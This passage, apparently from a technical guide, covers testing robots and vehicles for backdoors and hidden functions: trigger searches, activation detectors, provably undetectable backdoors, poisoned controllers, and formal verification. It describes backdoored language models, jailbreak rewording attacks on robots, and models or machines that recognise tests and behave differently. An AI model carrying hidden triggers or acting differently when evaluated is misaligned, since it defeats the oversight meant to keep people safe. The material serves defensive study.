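For a small data set, somebody can simply watch everything. At 30 seconds each, 202 demonstrations take 1 hour and 41 minutes. A viewer who knows the instruction has a good chance of noticing an arm that reaches for the wrong object. Spot checks are much weaker. If two of the 202 are poisoned, a random sample of 20 misses both with a probability of

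(182 × 181) ÷ (202 × 201) = 81%

Base models are trained on too many demonstrations for people to check by watching them. OpenVLA's developers trained it on about 970,000, which would take one person roughly four working years to watch. Watching the recordings also won't reveal tampering by a supplier who alters the training but not the recordings. Nobody seems to have measured how reliably people spot poisoned robot demonstrations.

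#### Searching for a small input that flips behaviour

In 2019 Bolun Wang and colleagues published Neural Cleanse, a method for checking models that sort pictures into classes. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model put any picture into that class. Normally the patch has to be large, since it must hide what is in the picture, but a small one may be enough if the model has a backdoor.

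Suppose the hospital robot's camera model has seven classes, and the program finds these patch sizes:

| Class | Smallest patch, in pixels | Distance from the median |
|---|---|---|
| Empty floor | 20 | 76 |
| Trolley | 88 | 8 |
| Person | 92 | 4 |
| Door | 96 | 0 |
| Bed | 100 | 4 |
| Wheelchair | 105 | 9 |
| Wall | 110 | 14 |

The median size is 96, and the median of the distances is 8. The outlier rule is

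index = distance from the median ÷ (1.4826 × median distance)

The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable with standard deviations if the sizes follow a bell curve. A class is suspicious if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. The index for "empty floor" is 76 ÷ 11.9 = 6.4, so that class is suspicious. A 20-pixel patch can make the robot classify a person as floor it can drive over. The inspector should print the patch and hold it in front of the robot.

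The rule also raises false alarms. If the values follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of clean classes fall that far below the median, so a clean model with seven classes would have roughly a 15% chance of at least one alarm. An alarm may also come from a weakness that nobody planted, which is just as dangerous to the person wearing the patch.

The method has since improved for the models that many robots and cars use to locate objects in a picture. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes a tool called ODSCAN. It picks a few pairs of object classes that an attacker is most likely to have linked, then searches for a patch that makes the model mistake one for the other. This takes a few hundred seconds per model. A search can still miss a backdoor that responds only to one exact pattern if it can't reconstruct that pattern.

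Vision-language-action models are harder to search because they have no short list of classes. OpenVLA describes each small movement with seven numbers, each with 256 possible levels, which makes about 7 × 10¹⁶ combinations for a single step. A builder wouldn't know which of them the search program should look for. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists PolicyCleanse, a tool that detects and removes backdoors in simpler simulated controllers. No published search appears to cover complete vision-language-action models.

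For planners built on language models, some tools can search for trigger words. Al Nahian and colleagues expect these tools to work poorly when a model has many triggers, because they look for one strong link between a word and an output. The researchers left testing this to future work.

#### Inspecting internal activations

Activations are the numbers a model calculates between its input and its output. They can change when a trigger appears, even before the robot does anything wrong. In 2024 Anthropic trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, and found that ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour. But a simple test on the activations detected it almost every time.

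Most of the work on robots dates from 2026. *TMT* (2026) describes a detector that learns what a model's activations look like in normal runs and raises an alarm when they differ. It needs access to the model's internals and a set of trusted runs, but no example of the trigger and no clean copy of the model. *TMT* counts a harmless run as a false alarm if it sets off the detector even once, which is the right measure because small error rates add up over a run. A detector that wrongly flagged one decision in 1,000 would interrupt 26% of harmless runs that were 300 decisions long.

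The trusted runs are a weak point. If the trigger is a blue mug, and one was in the laboratory during the recordings, the detector will learn to treat the backdoor's activations as normal.

In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) also try to keep the robot working. When the model's activations look abnormal, their program covers a small part of the picture and checks whether the activations return to normal. In tests on OpenVLA and another model, π0.5, this made the attacks less successful and preserved normal performance without retraining. The method works on visual triggers, so a trigger word in the instruction would need another defence.

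*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes a similar defence that blanks out suspicious areas unrelated to the task. That could be dangerous near people, because it could also blank out a hand reaching in from the side. A builder would need a separate sensor, unaffected by the blanking, to detect people.

*When Attention Betrays* (2026) reports tests of a defence that reconstructs parts of the model's internal representation. The tests covered four robot platforms, but 60% of the demonstrations were poisoned, compared with 1% to 4% in the attack studies. The defence may work differently when far fewer demonstrations are poisoned.

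#### Comparing independently trained models

Two models trained on different data from different suppliers are unlikely to have the same backdoor. The builder can run both and stop the robot when their outputs differ widely.

A related method gives a guarantee against a few poisoned examples. In 2020, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed splitting the training data into separate groups, training one model on each and letting the models vote. With five groups, two poisoned demonstrations can affect at most two models, and the other three can outvote them. But each model learns from about 40 demonstrations instead of 200, and the guarantee disappears if all five start from the same base model and it already contained the backdoor.

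Voting between models works better for a question like "is this a person?" than for movement. If one model steers left around a pillar and another steers right, both are correct, but averaging their steering would lead into the pillar. There appear to be no published tests of voting on vision-language-action models, although it is one of the few methods that don't depend on guessing what the trigger looks like.

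#### Retraining, pruning and filtering

The two-weight model shows why more training may not help. Clean examples contain no badge, so b is always 0, the second weight never causes an error, and training doesn't change it. In a real model, the backdoor and normal behaviour share weights, so retraining usually does some damage to the backdoor. Huang and colleagues trained one backdoored model on clean data for another 5,000 steps. The attack's success rate fell only from 86.4% to 73.4%, and the success rate on normal tasks fell from 95.2% to 90.2%.

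In Zhou and colleagues' tests, clean retraining mostly removed an older backdoor called BadVLA, leaving it with a 31.7% success rate on OpenVLA, but their own backdoor still succeeded 95.3% of the time. A builder can't know in advance which kind of backdoor a model has.

Pruning removes parts of a model that stay inactive on clean data, in the hope that the backdoor is among them. In the closest test on a robot model, Zhou and colleagues reset up to a fifth of the model's modules, and the attack still succeeded 90.4% of the time.

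Filtering the input has done little better. Li and colleagues added random noise to the pictures and made small changes to the instructions, but neither lowered the attack's success rate from 75%. Using a language model to screen the instructions for triggers lowered it to 55%. Putting a protective sentence before every instruction reduced both the attack's success rate and the robot's success rate at normal tasks to zero.

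### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

A backdoor can be impractical to find simply because the search takes too much computing. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* describes VillainNet, an attack on models that switch between billions of smaller networks according to conditions such as rain. The backdoor affects only one of these networks and had a 99% success rate when that network was active. Verifying such a model would take 66 times as much computing. The university says the attack could affect any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI, but that seems too broad, since the attack only works on this kind of switching model.

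Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that for some backdoors no efficient test exists. The paper has two main results, which rest on different assumptions.

The first applies to any model that sorts inputs into classes, but assumes that the inspector can only submit inputs and look at the answers, not examine the model's insides. The trigger works like a digital signature. Whoever has the secret key can set off the backdoor by slightly altering any input. Without the key, finding even one input on which the model differs from a version without the backdoor would be as hard as forging a signature. The proof therefore assumes that secure signatures exist, as does anyone who relies on signed updates.

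In the second result, the inspector has all the weights and the training data and still can't tell the difference. This holds only for certain simple models, and only if a particular mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. The attacker must also train the model, because the deception is hidden in the supposedly random numbers that training uses. A buyer who could repeat the training with their own random numbers would prevent this attack.

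The proof rules out a general scanner that could certify any model from any supplier as clean. But neither result shows that the backdoors in today's robot models are undetectable, and several of the methods above detect some of them. If an assurance case relies on a scan of the weights that found nothing, it has to name the kinds of backdoor the scan could have found.

#### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

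A builder may be able to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. In 2024, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, with Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa, showed this using a method that runs the model on other inputs and works out the answer for the original input from the results.

Suppose a model should multiply any number by 3, but somebody has planted a wrong answer for 7. The user never asks about 7. She picks a random number, say 5, asks about 7 + 5 = 12 and about 5, and subtracts:

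36 − 15 = 21

She gets the right answer, although the model would have given a wrong one for 7. One of the two questions might happen to hit another planted error, so she repeats this with several random numbers and takes the most common result. Because the numbers are random, the attacker can't prepare for her questions.

The method works because the correct answers follow a simple rule. The proofs cover functions that are close to linear or polynomial, and a few other well-behaved kinds. No such rule determines whether a picture shows a person, and adding a random picture to the original produces only noise. Nobody appears to have applied the method to a robot. It might suit a small component whose correct behaviour is nearly linear, but a builder could usually replace that component with ordinary code and have the code reviewed.

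### Dangerous instructions that a clean model accepts

A model without a backdoor can also be dangerous if it follows harmful instructions. In a 2025 study, Andrew Hundt, Rumaisa Azeem and colleagues gave language models instructions that someone might give a robot at home or at work. Every model approved at least one instruction that could cause serious harm, and most approved taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane.

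Tests on SafeAgentBench, a set of 750 household tasks for simulated robots, had similar results. The most cautious system refused only 10% of the dangerous tasks when the instructions described them in detail. In work presented at a robotics conference in 2025, Alexander Robey and colleagues used a program that rewords a request until the robot's language model complies. It succeeded with all three robots they tried, including a Unitree Go2 robot dog.

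These results are better evidence about the robots of 2024 and 2025 than about current ones. Written rules can also help. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that a model with safety rules agreed with people in about 84% of test cases about what a robot should do. Disagreement in the other 16% would still be far too much for a robot that lifts patients. In 2026 evidence from Altaweel and colleagues on a related skill, recognising harm in a finished plan, the weakest models missed about half.

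Vision-language-action models may not refuse anything, because they are trained mostly to follow instructions. Specially constructed inputs can also mislead them, and the choice of model can matter as much as any filter. In Li and colleagues' comparison, one kind of altered text froze the simulated arm in 79% of trials with OpenVLA but never with another model, π0-fast. On a real arm running π0-fast, though, a printed pattern led to failure in 42.5% of trials.

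An inspector can test a hospital robot with pairs of instructions that differ in one detail. The robot should obey "take the crutches to the man in bed 4" and refuse "take the crutches away from the man in bed 4". Without the harmless instructions, a robot that refuses everything would get a perfect score. The inspector should also judge the robot by the commands that reach its motors, because in the BadRobot experiments, published at a 2025 conference, some models refused in words but produced the harmful action anyway.

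The hospital should repeat the test whenever the language model changes. If the model runs on the supplier's server, the contract must require notice of each change, because the change won't be visible on the robot.

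## Testing for behaviour that rarely shows

Repeating a test gives a hospital more evidence about its robot, but a clean record proves less than it seems to. Suppose the robot makes 3,000 deliveries without hitting anyone. If its true collision rate per delivery were p, the chance of such a record would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below one collision in 1,000 deliveries. For n independent trials without a failure, the general rule is

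failure rate < about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence

At 50 deliveries a day, one collision in 1,000 deliveries would still mean one every 20 days. To support the limit suggested earlier, one collision with a person in ten years, the hospital would need 3 × 182,500 = 547,500 deliveries without such a collision. That would take one robot 30 years. For cars, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) write in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that demonstrating a fatality rate comparable to human drivers' would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving. After a software change, builders may have to collect new evidence.

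The rule also assumes that future deliveries will resemble the tested ones. Suppose a concealed function runs in only one place out of 1,000 and on only one day of the year. A test on a random day in a random place has a 1 in 365,000 chance of meeting both conditions. Over 1,000 such test days, the chance of seeing the function at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/365,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.27%

The tester would almost certainly record 1,000 clean days and correctly conclude that the robot misbehaves on fewer than 0.3% of random days. But whoever planted the function chose the place and date deliberately, and the robot may be certain to misbehave there on that date.

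### Setting the conditions instead of waiting for them

A tester can improve these odds by creating the conditions that might trigger the behaviour. In a simulator, 1,000 computers would take about six hours to try all 365,000 combinations of place and date at one minute each. But if the trigger also includes one of 10,000 badge patterns, the same computers would need almost seven years.

Testers can cover more conditions by testing every pair of values instead of every combination. Ten conditions with four possible values each have more than a million combinations, but about 30 well-chosen runs include every pair. Those runs would activate any trigger that depends on one or two conditions, as long as the tests include the triggering values.

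| Condition | How to vary it | Invented function it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Date and running time | Move the clock and the hour counter forward, past the end of the warranty | The robot slows down once the warranty expires |
| Place | Move the robot, or feed it maps and position signals from other sites | The robot stops inside a competitor's warehouse |
| Identity | Change badges, user accounts, the owner's name and the objects in view | The drawer opens for an account that the hospital has closed |
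| Network state | Disconnect the robot, slow its connection, or block only the maker's server | The speed limit rises when no server is keeping a log |

The robot may also get the time from satellites or a server. The tester has to change those times too, because a hidden function could detect the test by comparing them with the robot's own clock.

Running each test twice with only one condition changed, and comparing the commands sent to the motors, helps testers find small changes in behaviour. A test that records only a pass or a fail would miss a robot that brakes a little later on Sundays but still stops in time. Two runs are never quite identical, so the tester first repeats the unchanged test several times to measure how much the commands normally vary. A larger difference may still have a good reason, such as a lower speed limit at night, but the builder should be able to explain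 it.

Code reviewers use a log to find lines that never ran, and testers can use the same log to design the next test. If the code for "more than 5,000 hours" never ran, the tester sets the counter to 5,001. Some tools do this automatically by working out which input would satisfy the condition. They usually fail if the program compares the fingerprint of an input with a stored fingerprint, because working backwards from a fingerprint to the input is impractical. The log is also of little use for a trained model, which typically runs the same calculations whatever the camera shows.

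### From the simulator to the ward

Testing normally starts in simulation, moves to a closed course with dummies instead of people, and ends with trials on the road or in a hospital ward, where a supervisor can stop the machine. The simulator should run the same software file and settings as the finished machine.

*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) lists four levels at which testers describe a scenario: functional, abstract, logical and concrete. A functional scenario is an ordinary sentence, such as "a patient steps out of a doorway in front of the robot". An abstract scenario states the same event in a formal language that software can process. A logical scenario adds ranges of values, such as a walking speed of 0.2 to 1.5 m/s. A concrete scenario fixes every number so that someone else can repeat the test.

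#### How well simulation predicts reality

A machine may pass a test in a simulator that it would fail in reality, or fail one that it would pass. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found both kinds of error with a small car on indoor tracks. They tested a modular driving system and an end-to-end model, which turns camera images directly into driving commands. In one setup, the real car received only simulated sensor data as it drove. In another, called mixed reality, the researchers added simulated objects to the real sensor data.

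| Runs that failed | Real car and sensors | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular system, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end model, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end model, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

The 3 ÷ n rule is too rough for eight clean runs. An exact calculation puts the failure rate below 31%, but the real car failed half the time. When the researchers gave the modular planner the exact positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, so the real failures had come from perception. The test shows that a clean record in simulation can be badly wrong, though one toy-sized car and so few runs can't show how often this happens.

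More realistic images seem to bring simulated driving closer to real driving. In *Cam2Sim* (2026), a driving system failed a scenario every time in an ordinary simulator, but completed all three runs when the simulator used images reconstructed from real recordings. Its path was also closer to the one it had followed in reality.

Testers also have to choose what they compare. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares real stunts with 98 simulated ones. The shape of the car's path matched without adjustment, but its turning rate matched only after a correction for speed, because the real car reached 5.6 m/s and the simulated one 12.8 m/s. The comparison also exposed a defect that was not apparent from either the real or the simulated data alone.

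A cheaper method is to replay recorded drives and measure how far a model's planned path lies from the recorded one. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) checked whether scores from replayed drives predict how well eight driving methods perform when their actions affect what happens next. Distance from the recorded path did not (the correlation was −0.36, which could easily be chance). A score that included safety and progress did much better, with a correlation of 0.90. The driving was simulated, so the study doesn't show that the better score predicts performance on a road.

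The wider evidence is thin. Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 235 studies and found that only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and 91 reported no physical equipment. They also warn that simulated tests that share a modelling error don't count as independent evidence. If a simulator draws every pedestrian too clearly, a million runs without a failure therefore can't be counted as a million trials in the 3 ÷ n rule.

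#### Combining real and simulated runs

Simulation can make a small number of real tests more informative. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) pairs each real run with a simulation of the same situation, then uses the differences between their results to correct those from a much larger set of simulations.

Suppose a hospital measures how much clearance its robot leaves around people. The average is 1.00 m in 100 real deliveries and 1.10 m in simulations of the same deliveries. Another 900 simulated deliveries average 1.20 m, so the 100 real ones were probably harder than usual. The corrected estimate is

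1.00 + 0.8 × (1.20 − 1.10) = 1.08 m

where 0.8 reflects how closely the simulated and real results rise and fall together. If their correlation is 0.9, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by

1 − (900 ÷ 1,000) × 0.9² = 0.27

The 100 real deliveries then give an average as precise as about 370 would have given alone. If the correlation were only 0.3, they would match the precision of about 109. A more precise average won't reveal a function that has never run, and Luo and colleagues say that measuring rare extremes and testing for known failure modes are also essential, but outside their method's focus.

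### Tests that the machine can't recognise

Even a realistic test can mislead if the machine detects it and behaves differently, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Any difference between tests and normal use can reveal the test, including a published speed schedule, a new hour counter, a special user account or sensor readings without dirt and noise.

Simulated pictures can look so unlike real ones that a concealed function could probably use the difference to stay inactive in a simulator. In the indoor car experiment, simulated pictures scored 0.21 against real ones on a measure of image similarity where identical pictures score 1, while mixed-reality pictures scored 0.93.

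A robot that plans with a language model may be able to recognise tests even if nobody planted code for that purpose. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people.

Testers can make a test harder to recognise by building it from recordings of ordinary work and running it during a normal shift, with the usual accounts and a supervisor near the stop button. They can also repeat an official test after changing details that shouldn't matter. For example, a car on a closed track could follow the official speed schedule with a few turns of the steering wheel added, or keep driving for ten minutes after the schedule ends. If its behaviour differs from the official test by more than the normal variation between runs, the maker needs to explain the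 difference, even if nobody has found the code responsible.

#### Buying machines on the market

A maker that lends a machine for testing can prepare it beforehand, so it is better to buy one from an ordinary dealer who doesn't know what it is for. EU Regulation 2019/1020 lets market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check products on sale, buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. For road vehicles, Regulation 2018/858 requires each member state to carry out at least one test a year for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered the year before, and at least five in total.

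Tests on such a small sample work best when every machine of a model has the same software. If a maker put a hostile version on one robot in 100, an authority that bought five would have a 5% chance of getting a hostile one, and would have to buy 299 for a 95% chance. Comparing software fingerprints from robots already in use would be much cheaper.

A connected robot can also report its location, and the maker could send a clean update to any robot that appears in a known test laboratory. The authority should therefore keep the robot in an ordinary building, register it to an ordinary user and record the software's fingerprint before and after each connection. It also needs to repeat the tests after major updates, without advance notice.

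### Searching for failures

Randomly chosen scenarios waste many runs on situations almost any machine can handle. Search-based testing uses the result of each run to look for a more dangerous scenario. A common score is the time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A 15 m gap closing at 3 m/s gives five seconds. If having a pedestrian start walking half a second later reduces this to three seconds, the program tries an even later start. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) proposes a search in two stages.

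The other people in a scenario should also behave believably. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which generates crashes in which people form an intention, notice the risk, react and then collide. Overall, their reaction timing and braking strength were closer to those in real crashes than what competing methods produced. CrashSim should help builders prepare a car for ordinary human mistakes. It may be less useful against someone who drives strangely on purpose, because crash records are unlikely to contain that behaviour.

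A search can prove that a failure exists, but it can't measure how common the failure is. If it produces 40 collisions in 1,000 runs, that doesn't mean the car's collision rate is 4%, because the program selected runs that were likely to be dangerous. A search also needs a score that improves as it gets closer to a failure. A robot programmed to swerve on 21 November may drive perfectly on the 20th, so the score for that day wouldn't direct the search towards the 21st.

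### A backdoor that the search missed

Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, in *BADControl*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, show that a search can fail even without an exact date or password to find. They planted backdoors in the controllers that adjust a car's speed and steering. Many of these depend on only a few numbers. One common type, PID, uses three:

command = Kp × error + Ki × (error added up over time) + Kd × (rate of change of the error)

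In cruise control, the error is the difference between the actual gap to the vehicle ahead and the desired one. LQR, the other type of controller attacked, can combine several measurements, such as the gap and the relative speed. By altering some of the driving data that engineers use to tune a controller, an attacker can make it overreact when the vehicle ahead speeds up and slows down in one particular rhythm.

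In simulated cruise-control tests with the backdoor, every run ended in a crash when the vehicle ahead accelerated and braked hard, at 3.5 to 5 m/s². With gentler manoeuvres, 33% of the PID runs and 78% of the LQR runs ended in a crash. No run with the same manoeuvres ended in a crash without the backdoor. In a lane-keeping test, the car with the backdoored PID controller moved 62% of its width into the next lane. The attack also worked on small laboratory robots, which had no collisions without the trigger.

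The researchers then tried to find the backdoors with Acero, a leading search tool for driving software. They ran it 30 times on each of the two controllers, for more than 15 hours per controller, and it found one crash in the 60 runs. At every step, Acero chose the action that most reduced the time to collision, but triggering a backdoor crash required letting that time increase for a while first. A tool that searches over whole manoeuvres might do better, but the paper reports results only for Acero.

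### One measurement instead of an endless search

An inspector who knows how such a controller works doesn't have to guess the manoeuvre. For moderate movements, a car with a PID or LQR controller is approximately linear, so doubling a disturbance roughly doubles the response, and the response to two disturbances together is roughly the sum of the responses to each.

Any pattern of speeding up and slowing down is a sum of oscillations, some slow and some fast. A linear system responds to each oscillation at the same frequency and multiplies its size by a factor called the gain. The inspector can therefore measure the gain at one frequency after another (a frequency sweep) and predict the response to manoeuvres nobody has tried.

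In this invented example, the car follows 15 m behind another car, which moves up to 2 m forwards or backwards from its expected position.

| Time for one oscillation | Gain | Change in the gap | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 0.5 | 1.0 m | 14.0 m |
| 15 s | 0.8 | 1.6 m | 13.4 m |
| 8 s | 8 | 16 m | None, the cars collide |
| 4 s | 0.6 | 1.2 m | 13.8 m |
| 2 s | 0.1 | 0.2 m | 14.8 m |

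The inspector can find the dangerous row without risking a crash. If the disturbance is 10 cm, a gain of 8 changes the gap by 80 cm, which is easy to measure and leaves more than 14 m to spare.

1. Put the car on a closed course or connect its controller to a simulated car.
2. Add a small, regular oscillation to the measured distance.
3. Wait until the response settles, then divide its size by the size of the oscillation.
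4. Repeat from slow oscillations to fast ones, with smaller steps wherever the gain rises.

The sweep takes about three and a half hours if the oscillations go from 60 seconds down to one in steps of 5%, with ten oscillations per step. An inspector who has the controller's numbers and a good model of the car can calculate the same curve in seconds, then measure a few points to check it.

A very narrow peak could still fall between two steps. Brakes have a maximum force and tyres slip, so the response to a large disturbance may not be a scaled-up version of the response to a small one. The inspector should repeat the sweep at several speeds and try larger disturbances in simulation. The highest gain bounds only the total energy of the response. A short burst can briefly move the car further than one would expect from that gain, so the limit needs a safety margin.

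### Limiting the gain when tuning the controller

A builder can also prevent the peak when choosing the controller's numbers, even without knowing whether anyone has altered the data. Burbano and colleagues tested two ways to do this.

The simpler one, regularisation, penalises large numbers. For a PID controller, the tuning program minimises

tuning error + λ × (Kp² + Ki² + Kd²)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Smaller numbers usually make the controller react less sharply. The researchers tried values of λ from 0.01 to 100 and reported the lowest peak gain for each poisoned controller. The paper gives decibels, converted here into factors.

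| Poisoned controller | Peak gain without the penalty | Peak gain with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PID | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Cruise control, LQR | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Lane keeping, PID | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Lane keeping, LQR | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The penalty made no difference to the LQR cruise controller, which had the highest peak. In LQR tuning, the penalty applies to intermediate values, which the program can still turn into a controller with a sharp peak. For PID, a very strong penalty pushes all three of the controller's numbers towards zero, and at zero the controller does nothing.

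For LQR, the researchers therefore developed a stronger defence called robust optimisation. The builder decides how far an attacker might have altered any value in the data, ε, and the highest gain the car may have, γ. In the example above, a gain of 7.5 would use up the whole 15 m gap, so a cautious builder might set γ at 2. The program then looks for the controller with the best ordinary performance that satisfies

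peak gain < γ for every data set within ε of the recorded one

If the attacker stayed within ε, the original data set is one of these, so the limit holds for the real car as well as for the one the poisoned data describe.

There are infinitely many such data sets, and no program can check them one at a time. The researchers use a theorem called the matrix S-lemma to replace all these checks with one. A simple version shows the idea. Suppose someone wants to prove that 9 − x² is positive for every x for which 4 − x² is at least zero. Instead of trying every x, she subtracts:

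(9 − x²) − (4 − x²) = 5

The result is positive for every x, so whenever 4 − x² is at least zero, 9 − x² is at least 5. In the controller problem, the condition on the data replaces 4 − x², and the limit on the gain replaces 9 − x². Both involve tables of numbers instead of a single x, and the program must also find how many times to subtract the first from the second. Standard software can solve this problem.

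In the cruise-control test, the defence removed the peak, and the controller's response stayed very close to that of the clean version. The researchers report that the attacker could no longer cause crashes in several simulations. The guarantee applies only if the attacker changed no value by more than ε, and choosing a very large ε to be safe may leave no controller that also drives well. The guarantee also depends on a linear model of the car.

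Both the sweep and the defence apply only to the set of controller values the builder tuned or the inspector measured. If the firmware holds a second set that takes over on a certain date, a sweep before that date will miss it. The inspector therefore has to find and sweep every stored set, and repeat the work whenever an update changes them.

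## Proving limits and enforcing them independently

Tests cover only the conditions that an inspector thinks to try, and mathematicians have shown that no tool can determine, for every possible robot program, whether it could ever hurt someone. A builder can still prove that a program obeys particular limits if it was written with proof in mind, and can add circuits and brakes that enforce some limits even if the program is hostile.

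### Why no tool can judge every program

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, gave a short proof for viruses, which are programs that copy themselves into other programs. The same argument works for robots. Suppose somebody claims to have a checker that examines any program and always answers correctly, either "harmful" or "harmless". A programmer could then put the checker inside a robot program that does the following:

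1. Run the checker on this very program.
2. If the answer is "harmless", drive into the nearest person.
3. If the answer is "harmful", stay parked for good.

The robot hits someone if the checker returns "harmless" and never moves if it returns "harmful". Either result is wrong, so the checker can't exist.

This program is contrived, but the problem is general. Henry Rice proved in 1951 that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. To see why, one can write a robot program that does any chosen calculation with the motors off and then swerves. The robot swerves only if the calculation ends. A tool that could always predict whether the robot will swerve could therefore determine whether any calculation ends, and Alan Turing had already shown that no general method can do that.

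These proofs assume unlimited memory. A real robot has a finite number of possible states, so a tool could in principle check them all, but even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, which is too many to check in practice.

A tool can still be right about a particular program. Cohen adds that any given virus can be detected by some scheme, although no scheme detects every virus. A tool can avoid approving anything harmful by rejecting every program it can't prove safe. It will also reject some safe programs, but the builder can rewrite those until the tool accepts them.

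Some vehicle software suits this approach. According to *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026), the control units in Scania's trucks call each program every 10 milliseconds. The program reads some values, does a calculation and writes the results. It typically contains no loop that could run forever and no function that calls itself, so a verification tool has far fewer cases to check.

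A hospital can therefore require a robot's maker to prove that the program stays within certain limits, and refuse the robot if the maker can't, without having to find the harm in the program itself.

### A proof can be correct and still miss the danger

Suppose the hospital robot passes every requested speed v through this rule:

if v is greater than 1.5, send 1.5 to the motors; otherwise send v

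The builder wants to prove that the motors never get a number above 1.5. If v is greater than 1.5, they get exactly 1.5. Otherwise, they get v, which is at most 1.5. These two cases cover infinitely many numbers, more than any amount of testing could check.

But a request for −10 also passes, and the robot reverses at 10 m/s. The proof is correct, but the builder should have proved a limit that covers both directions.

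The rule also fails when v is "not a number", a special value computers use for results such as zero divided by zero. This value never counts as greater than 1.5, so the program sends it to the motors. The proof covered only ordinary numbers. A better rule sends v only if it lies between −0.3 and 1.5 and sends 0 in every other case, including this one.

### Checking every state of a robot's ethical rules

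A model checker is a program that works through every state a system can reach and tests whether a stated property holds. If it finds a violation, it prints the steps that led to it. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) used one to check a robot's "ethical layer", software that removes the worst actions before the robot chooses among the rest.

The layer came from an earlier experiment with small wheeled robots. One robot had to reach a target without falling into a hole, while other robots, standing in for humans, headed for the same hole. The layer predicted the result of each possible action for everyone involved. The suggested scores, where higher was worse, were 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole, so the robot would bump into a person if that kept them out of the hole. The robot saved a single stand-in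 every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

The physical world has too many states for a model checker, so Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the experiment on a grid of five squares by five with the hole in the middle. The robot could reach any square in one move, and each of the two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. The model checker gave three results:

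- The robot always reaches its target.
- The claim that no human ever falls in is false. One of them never does, but the other falls in with a probability of 71.9%.
- If the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, she doesn't fall in.

The last result holds for both humans, including the one who usually falls. The robot always moved first to the far corner, the safe square closest to its target, which put the hole between it and the second human. That left it no safe path, so the guarantee didn't apply. A buyer who read only the theorem would greatly overestimate the robot's safety record.

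Dennis and colleagues also checked the layer without the grid. They gave it four actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 16⁴ = 65,536 cases. In every case, the layer chose an action that would leave a human in the hole only if all the other actions would too. This result is more useful to an inspector because it covers the decision rule in any surroundings. If somebody had reversed a sign so that the layer preferred harm, the model checker would have found a violation.

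However, the proof applies to a new version written in Java, not to the program that ran on the physical robots. The layer also looks only one action ahead, so it may choose a harmless action that leaves only harmful ones afterwards.

### A helicopter that attackers couldn't take over

Most robot software has far too many states for a model checker to visit. Theorem proving uses a logical argument to cover all of them, as the two cases did for the speed rule. People or programs write the argument, and a proof checker verifies each step.

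The best-known test of this method on vehicles was High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its teams rebuilt the software of a hobby quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot (10 m) helicopter that can fly itself. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that when the aircraft ran their original software, professional attackers easily took over the quadcopter and broke into the helicopter within an hour.

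Each aircraft has a flight computer, which flies it, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera. The helicopter's mission software was originally one large program on Linux, so a flaw in the camera software could expose all of it. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, describe how the engineers changed this:

1. They ran the old mission software inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, on top of a small program called seL4. This made nothing safer yet.
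2. They split the software into several virtual machines with only a few narrow connections between them.
3. They rewrote the critical parts, such as encryption and communication, as small separate programs in a language that prevents common memory errors.
4. They left the camera software in its own virtual machine and assumed that an attacker would take it over.

seL4 is a kernel, the innermost part of an operating system. A program running on it needs a token, called a capability, for every piece of memory, device or connection it uses. Mathematicians and programmers have proved that the kernel's C code does what its specification states, and that no program can change data without permission. If the camera software has no token for the flight computer's connection, it can't send anything there, whatever code an attacker loads into it.

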